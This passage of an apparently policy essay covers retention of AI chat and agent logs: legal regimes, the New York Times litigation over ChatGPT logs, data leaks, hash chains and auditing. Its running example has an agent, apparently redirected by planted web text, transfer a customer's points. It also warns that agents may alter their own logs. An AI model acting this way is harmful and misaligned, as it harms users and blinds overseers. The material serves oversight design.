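- **Separation.** The provider could store names and accounts apart from the text, as the 2024 ruling suggests for internet addresses. But a chat that begins "My sister Anna Keller has just been diagnosed" identifies people without any account number.
- **Targeting.** SpaceNet lets a country require retention of traffic and location data from everyone who uses a phone at a strategic place, such as an airport. Agents that can spend money are arguably a similar point of concentrated risk. The analogy is untested, and the court was not discussing content.
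- **National security.** A government facing a real and foreseeable threat could order blanket retention for a limited time. France shows how temporary measures can last, since its prosecutors have continuously affirmed such a threat since 1994. Under SpaceNet, investigators also could not use data kept on this ground for ordinary crimes.
- **Quick freezes.** These are the safest option legally and can be wider than they sound. The CJEU accepts freezes that cover victims, their contacts and particular places, as long as the data could help to explain a serious crime. By analogy, an investigator might freeze every surviving session in which an agent had opened the fare-comparison page.

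The German law also exempted telephone counselling lines for people in psychological or social crises, and about 1,300 organisations were on the register. The obvious AI equivalent is a companion or crisis chatbot, whose conversations are among the most private that an AI company holds. But a full exemption would suit AI badly, because after a suicide it could leave the family with no evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

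The combined scheme suggested earlier, with a year of metadata and 90 days of content from ordinary chats, would therefore probably fail in the EU if it were a legal duty covering everyone. A six-month duty limited to agents that can act has a better chance. The AI Act's six-month rule applies only to listed high-risk uses, and data protection law overrides it where the two conflict, which should make it easier to defend.

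### Approval in China

In CSET's translation of China's Cybersecurity Law, neither the duty to assist the police nor the limit on official use of information mentions a court warrant.

Article 35 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires police and national security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" before they obtain data for an investigation. Under 2019 police rules on electronic evidence, the head of the department handling the case must approve a request to a company and issue a written notice that identifies the data. The Personal Information Protection Law allows state bodies to handle personal information only as far as their duties require. They must also notify the people concerned, unless the law requires secrecy or notice would obstruct their work.

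China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence, with exceptions for national security and criminal investigation. In 2019 the national legislature's legal office relied on this protection to object to local rules that let traffic police read the phone records of people involved in road accidents. Accident investigation apparently did not fall under either exception.

China and the EU differ mainly in who approves a request for logs. In China it is usually a more senior officer in the same police force, who shares the investigator's interest in solving the case. The CJEU requires approval from a court or an independent body when the intrusion is serious. European practice does not always match the court's rulings. Poland, for example, does not limit access to investigations of serious crimes.

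### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

AI logs can also end up with people outside safety work and the police. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, issued the preservation order mentioned earlier.

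According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people using ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, or ChatGPT Enterprise, whose exclusion the court confirmed on 27 May.

OpenAI objected that the demand was "vastly overbroad" and based on speculation that the logs might help the newspaper. It also argued that the order forced it to break its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. It asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. Meanwhile, it moved the data into a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

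The duty ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI said it would continue to store a limited set of data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper still wanted it. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK were no longer subject to the duty. If someone in Ohio deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, they would have expected it to be gone by July, but it may still have been stored after the order ended.

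Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised chats. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI had drawn them at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, well before the preservation order.

Analytics Insight's *Judge orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI argued 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. Judge Wang considered the rest useful too, for example in judging OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. In ordering the handover, she also relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that restricted much of the data to the lawyers.

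The company proposed to search the logs itself and hand over only the chats that involved the newspapers' work, but Wang refused. On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

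Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, for concealing its search tools for two years.

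*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the newspapers first asked for 120 million chats and settled for 20 million. They now claim that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised chats, which it used internally to measure how far ChatGPT infringed other people's rights, and that the sample they received was too heavily redacted to use. OpenAI rejects the accusations, citing the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

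People wrote these chats to get a recipe or help with an essay, and the chats became evidence in a dispute between companies. If the newspapers are right about the database, OpenAI had already used the chats for a second purpose itself. An archive kept for incident investigation would also attract requests from litigants. An employer suing a former employee, or a husband in a divorce, could ask a court for the other side's prompts. American courts generally consider whether a record is relevant and whether the burden of producing it is reasonable, regardless of why the company kept it.

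A retention law should therefore restrict what anyone may use the records for. Under EU case law, officials may read retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping it, or for a more important one. The German law applied a similar limit to companies. For AI, such a limit would stop a provider from training models on chats it had kept only because the law required it. The law should not ban all use of the records in lawsuits, because the Tumbler Ridge families needed ChatGPT logs for theirs. It could allow the records in claims that arise from the incident and exclude them from unrelated ones.

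### An access procedure for AI logs

Suppose a country has an AI incident office, and a six-month retention rule has preserved the record of the session in which the agent took the customer's points. On 12 May the office sends the provider a preservation hold. It needs no approval for this, because a short hold stops deletion without letting anyone read the record. Reading the record would then take eight steps.

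| Step | In the stolen-points case |
|---|---|
| 1. A triggering incident | The customer complains that an agent transferred 40,000 points without her permission |
| 2. A named authority | Only the incident office may request the record |
| 3. A specific request | The office asks for one session on 3 March, from 10:31 to 10:45, and explains why it needs the content |
| 4. Independent approval | A judge approves the request on 14 May |
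| 5. Redaction | The provider masks the customer's password and the name of her travelling companion |
| 6. A record of each access | Two investigators open the session on 18 May, and the system records their names, the time and the reason |
| 7. Notice | The office tells the customer what it read |
| 8. Deletion | The office destroys its copy once the case and any appeal are over |

If the law didn't require a triggering incident, officials could browse the archive in the hope of finding something. But a strict requirement would exclude near misses, where nobody has been hurt and nobody complains. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, and that no widely used system does this for AI. The law could also accept a documented hazard as a trigger, such as a planted instruction that a filter caught in time. Officials would have to write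 down their grounds so that a judge could check them.

Naming one authority keeps the number of readers small and makes it clear whom to blame for a leak. When more agencies have access, retained data tends to be used for more purposes. In France, customs, tax and intelligence officers can all obtain some retained communications data. But a single office may be slow or short of technical staff, and it may have a conflict of interest when another part of the government is involved, as in the Australian Medicare dispute. Police could still seize the logs under their ordinary powers unless the law applied the limit to them too.

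A request for specific sessions protects other customers, but investigators often don't know which sessions they need. The office might start with the count-only search suggested earlier, then request individual sessions. This works only if the provider searches honestly. The newspapers' allegations against OpenAI, if true, show how a company could understate what it can find. An inspector could test the provider's search by hiding a few known examples in the data and checking that the search finds them.

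Independent approval is the safeguard the CJEU has insisted on most firmly, and it takes the most time. Suppose a mother finds at 11 p.m. that her son is missing, and his last conversation was with a companion chatbot. The chat might show where he went, but no judge is available until morning. Irish law has an emergency procedure that preserves certain data for 72 hours, or 96 in exceptional circumstances, while officials seek authorisation, but preserving the evidence does not help find him that night.

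When someone's life is in danger, the office should be able to read the recent messages immediately and apply to a judge within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, it would have to destroy its copy. The Tele2 ruling allows for urgent cases like this. Officials may start to call routine requests urgent, so the office should publish how many emergency requests it made and how many the judges later rejected. Judges may also approve ordinary requests with little thought, especially if they don't understand the technology. Some requests could go ahead without a judge's approval, such as asking which model version ran on 3 March, which reveals nothing about the customer. The CJEU's 2024 ruling generally requires no prior review where the intrusion is minor.

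Redaction can hide evidence or leave the customer identifiable. If the provider masks every account number, it will hide account 5590, where the stolen points went. If it masks too little, someone who knows the customer's travel plans may recognise her without her name, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that pseudonyms do not fully protect people in logs. A provider under suspicion could also use privacy as an excuse to black out its own mistakes. A sensible compromise is to store the unredacted original under seal and let the investigator ask the judge to unmask a particular field.

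The German law had a good model for recording access. Each time someone opened the data, two authorised people had to take part, and the company had to log the time, the people, and the nature and purpose of the access. It could use these entries only to check compliance with data protection rules, and had to delete them after a year. This adds little burden, although the entries form a sensitive list of people whose chats someone has investigated. The entries help only if someone reads them, so an outside auditor should check a sample. For AI incidents a year may be too short, since a customer might find out later than that that her record was opened.

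People can't complain about a search they never hear of, which is why the Tele2 ruling requires authorities to notify them once notice no longer endangers the investigation. Immediate notice could warn a thief to empty account 5590. It could also harm a user whose violent partner reads her email. A judge could allow a delay with a fixed end date, and the office could ask the user for a safe way to reach her. For large automated searches, writing to everyone whose chat the software scanned would alarm thousands of people for little benefit. It seems enough to publish the number of chats scanned and notify only the users whose chats a person read. The sister mentioned in the cancer patient's chat would probably never hear about the search, because the office may have no way to contact her.

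Deletion limits the damage from a later leak, and one of the CJEU's objections in 2014 was that the directive did not ensure irreversible destruction. But investigators may need old evidence to test a new theory. If the airline loses points in the same way two years later, they will want to compare the two attacks. They could keep the planted text, the model version and their findings, and destroy the customer's messages. The law should also name who can extend the deadline, and for how long. OpenAI's preservation duty ended in September 2025, but one side's continuing demand was enough to keep months of chats from people outside the dispute in storage.

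## Protecting the logs from leaks, alteration and gaps

An access procedure doesn't protect an archive that people can open without following it. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked which of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's systems they could reach from the internet. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. One table, log_stream, had more than a million entries, including users' chats in plain text and the secret keys of internal services.

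Wiz says it found the database through a routine search. The researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and then tried connections that ordinary websites do not use, two of which led to the database. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. The entries began on 6 January, and Fortune (2025) covered the discovery on 31 January, so the table held less than four weeks of records.

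A later and far larger exposure involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' messages to other companies' models. According to 404 Media, an independent researcher found that he could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the company had misconfigured its storage service. The files included users' complete chat histories. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that he alerted the company on 20 January 2026 and that it fixed the error within hours. He found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested.

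Bondu, which makes AI toys, also left more than 50,000 children's chat logs open to anyone with a Gmail account, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). In October 2026, researchers found more than 144,000 chat logs in public storage belonging to 302.ai, an intermediary between customers and AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that some contained home addresses and others came from a sex doll manufacturer's support chatbot. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the files.

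### How much a leak exposes

At a constant volume, a 180-day archive holds six times as many conversations as a 30-day one, but a leak also exposes whatever arrives while it stays open. If a service receives v conversations a day, keeps each one for T days and leaks for L days, the total exposed is

v × (T + L)

If a service logs one million conversations a day and a leak lasts 20 days, a 30-day archive exposes 50 million conversations and a 180-day archive exposes 200 million. The longer archive exposes only four times as many, although its retention period is six times as long, because both archives keep receiving new logs during the leak. Very short retention therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* describes a leak at Vyro AI, a maker of chat and image apps, whose exposed server held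 only a few days of logs at a time. A thief who came back every few days could have built up a much longer record as new logs arrived.

Attackers can steal prompts without access to the log archive. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained unique web links and working passwords or keys, so any use of one meant that somebody had read that prompt. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

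In the largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos took this as a sign that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests had a zero data retention setting. A shorter retention period would not stop an attacker who copies live traffic, so retention is not to blame for every leak.

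The archive is also rarely the only copy. Together AI, which runs models for other businesses, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the private store, and an intruder downloaded the samples (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). Prompts can leak even earlier, from the web page where the user types them. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 AI chat sites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

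A provider can limit the damage from a leak by keeping secrets out of the logs. When an intruder broke into NEAR AI in November 2026 and took the chat histories and logs of 18 agents, two customers' access keys were exposed in logs, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The provider could also encrypt each month's records with a different key and store the keys apart. A thief who got one encryption key could then read only one month of a six-month archive, which removes much of the extra risk of keeping the archive.

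### How a hash chain reveals a change

The DeepSeek database gave visitors full control, according to Wiz, so an intruder could have changed the logs as well as read them. An employee with the right access can also change logs at any provider, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

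h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, h(i) is the resulting hash, and ‖ joins two items end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this old idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to prove when a document was written.

A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. Each entry is a number, which is joined to the end of the previous hash and divided by 97. The remainder is the new hash. The chain starts from 0. For the second entry, 40000, the previous hash is 66, so the joined number is 6640000 and the new hash is 59.

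| Entry | What the agent did | Entry as a number | Original hash | Hash if entry two becomes 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a web page at 10:36 | 1036 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | Transferred 40,000 points | 40000 | 59 | 35 |
| 3 | Wrote to the customer at 10:44 | 1044 | 23 | 1 |

Suppose an employee changes entry two to make the theft look like 4,000 points. An investigator who repeats the calculation for that entry gets 35, not the 59 recorded in the log. If the employee also replaces the 59 with 35, the check fails at entry three, where the calculation now gives 1 instead of the recorded 23.

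With only 97 possible remainders, about one change in 97 would go undetected. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same result.

### Why someone outside needs the latest hash

The employee could also recalculate every hash from entry two onwards. The log would then end in 1 instead of 23, and every step would pass the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so someone can delete the last entries and leave a shorter log that still passes.

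Both tricks fail if an outside party, such as a regulator or the independent custodian suggested earlier, already holds the latest hash and the number of entries. In the example, that party would have "23, three entries" on file, which would reveal nothing about the conversations. Without such a party, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, other people still have to trust the company that runs the log.

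The provider has to send the hash often, because it can rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent one without being detected. If it sends a hash only at midnight, someone could alter the record of the 10:42 transfer at any time until then. Sending one every minute would leave at most a minute to make changes, and at 32 bytes each, a year of hashes would take up only about 17 megabytes.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent with access to its own logging system may alter it. The recorder therefore needs permissions that the agent does not have.

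A broken chain proves that the log changed, but it cannot bring back the original entry. Investigators still need a second copy for that.

### Deleting the content and keeping the proof

A provider can delete a customer's message without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only a hash of the message and the message itself is stored elsewhere. If the message were in the chain, deleting it would break every later link. When the retention period ends, the provider deletes the message but keeps the hash, so the chain can still be verified.

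*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, erases the content of old log entries but keeps the entries themselves, and it records each erasure in the chain as a new event. An auditor can therefore tell a scheduled deletion from a message that disappeared before its retention period ended.

If the customer saved the agent's final message, an investigator could hash her copy a year later and see whether it matches the leftover hash. But someone could also use the leftover hash to recover a short deleted text by guessing. To find out which four-digit account number a deleted entry contained, they could hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the text. The customer would then need her own copy of the number to prove that her message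 was genuine.

The remaining entries still show who used the service and when, so they need a deletion date too. After that date, the provider can delete the oldest entries and keep the hash of the last one deleted as the new start of the chain.

### What the chain leaves out

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the recorded events, but not that every event was recorded. Suppose the provider's recorder stopped at 10:42 on 3 March, restarted a minute later and missed the transfer. The entries on either side of the gap would still link together correctly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a system that uses a hash chain, explicitly disclaims any guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

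*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment is small, but the result follows from how a hash chain works, because an event that never entered the log changes no hash.

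To find gaps, an inspector needs a second record to compare with the log. Billing records work well because a provider loses money on any request it fails to count, and the customer also has the invoice. If a travel agency paid for 12,400 requests in March and the log has 12,388, the inspector can ask about the other 12. The two systems may have assigned requests made around midnight at the start or end of the month to different months. But if the agency's own software shows that all 12 were made within one minute on 3 March, the provider needs to give another explanation.

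An inspector can also compare the number of tokens in the log with the number billed to the customer. If the log has every request but a third less text than the customer paid for, the provider may be leaving out the reasoning traces. Free chatbots have no invoices, so an inspector would have to use counts from the network equipment in front of the model. For an agent's actions, the best check may be another company's records, such as an airline's list of transfers.

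### Sending test requests

An inspector can also send requests through ordinary accounts, note the exact text and time, and later ask the provider for the records. If a share p of all records is missing at random, the chance that at least one of n test records is among them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An inspector who runs 300 test requests has a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of records are missing, but only a 26% chance if one in 1,000 is missing. A provider that removed a single embarrassing conversation would almost certainly pass. Test requests are a good way to find a faulty recorder, but the outside hash is a better check for targeted deletions.

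The tests have to look like normal use, or a provider could handle them with special care. They should go through every customer route, including the app, the API and other companies' clouds. Some should be requests that the provider will refuse, because the Dragos results show that a request can reach a provider's systems and be rejected before any model runs. A recorder attached to the model would miss it.

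Dragos has shown that outsiders can run such tests on a large scale. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many AI hosts, is adapting the method for continuous checks, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Planted links can also reveal records that should not exist. According to KBY Technologies, Dragos sent a Chinese AI lab's model a prompt containing a secret link, and 24 days later someone posted the link in a workplace chat, where people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. However, an unopened link does not prove that the provider deleted the prompt.

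A provider may still have a record but be unable to read it after changing its encryption keys, moving to a new storage system or retiring the software that read the old format. The inspector should therefore ask for a record that is five months old, which leaves time for such changes but is clearly covered by a six-month rule. The easiest way is to send test requests at one inspection and ask for their records at the next. The inspector then knows what the records should contain and doesn't have to open a real customer's conversation.

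### A checklist for an auditor

| Check | What the auditor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open storage | Looks for databases and files that anyone can reach from the internet | Any log opens without a login |
| Stray copies | Lists every place where prompts are stored, including test data and backups | A copy is not on the provider's list or has no deletion date |
| Theft | Plants harmless working keys in test prompts | Anyone uses a key |
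| Staff access | Compares approvals with the access record, which at Anthropic is a log that reviewers cannot modify | Someone opened a conversation without approval |
| Recorder permissions | Tries to change an entry from an agent's account and from a developer's | Either attempt succeeds |
| Alteration | Recalculates the chain and compares it with the hash and entry count held outside | The hash differs, or entries are missing |
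| Counts | Compares a month's log with invoices and customers' own records | A difference that the provider cannot explain |
| Test requests | Sends at least 300 through all routes, including some that the provider will refuse | A record is missing or incomplete |
| Retrieval | Asks for a five-month-old agent session with every field the law requires | It arrives late, in part or in unreadable form |
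| Deletion | Asks for a test record that is past its maximum period | The content still exists without a legal reason |

The auditor should choose the dates and accounts without warning, because a provider that knows which month the auditor will examine could repair only that month's logs.

### What penalty a large provider would notice

China's highest fine for a company under the log article is about $1.5 million, which an AI company with revenue of $30 billion a year would earn in 26 minutes. The fine for a first failure equals eight seconds of that revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that fails to keep a high-risk system's logs will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be $900 million.

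Even that may be too little when a log could make the company lose a large lawsuit. Suppose the company expects to pay $400 million in damages if the log survives and nothing if it disappears, and there is a one in five chance that anyone will discover the deletion. Deleting the log then saves money on average unless the fine is more than $400 million ÷ 0.2, or $2 billion. If better audits raise the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over $800 million is enough, which the 3% limit allows. Spending more on audits can therefore deter deletion as well as a much larger fine would.

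A court could also remove the benefit of deleting a record by presuming that the missing record would have supported the injured person. American federal courts can already do this for lost electronic evidence, but only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it, which is hard to prove. A retention law could drop the intent requirement for records the provider had a duty to keep. Providers would then sometimes be penalized for honest software faults, so they should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence. The presumption would do little in the stolen-points case, because hardly anyone would sue over 40,000 points.

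Losing customers can hurt a provider more than a fine. After the Dragos tests, OpenRouter removed three hosts from its platform and withdrew the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints, the connections through which customers reach a model. It wants assurances and validation before it restores any of them. This seriously harms a small host that gets its customers through OpenRouter, but it would matter less to a frontier provider that sells directly to millions of people. A regulator could similarly bar a frontier provider from signing up new customers for a particular service, such as agents that make payments, until it passes the test it failed. Larger businesses would lose more revenue, and existing customers would keep their service.

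The law also has to balance the penalties for leaks and missing logs. If the penalty for a leak is far larger, a provider is safest recording as little as it can. And if the fine is the same for a gap the provider reports as for one an inspector finds, the provider has little reason to look for gaps. A provider that discovers its recorder failed for six hours, reports the failure within days and warns the affected customers should pay a much smaller fine than one that waits for the auditor to find it.
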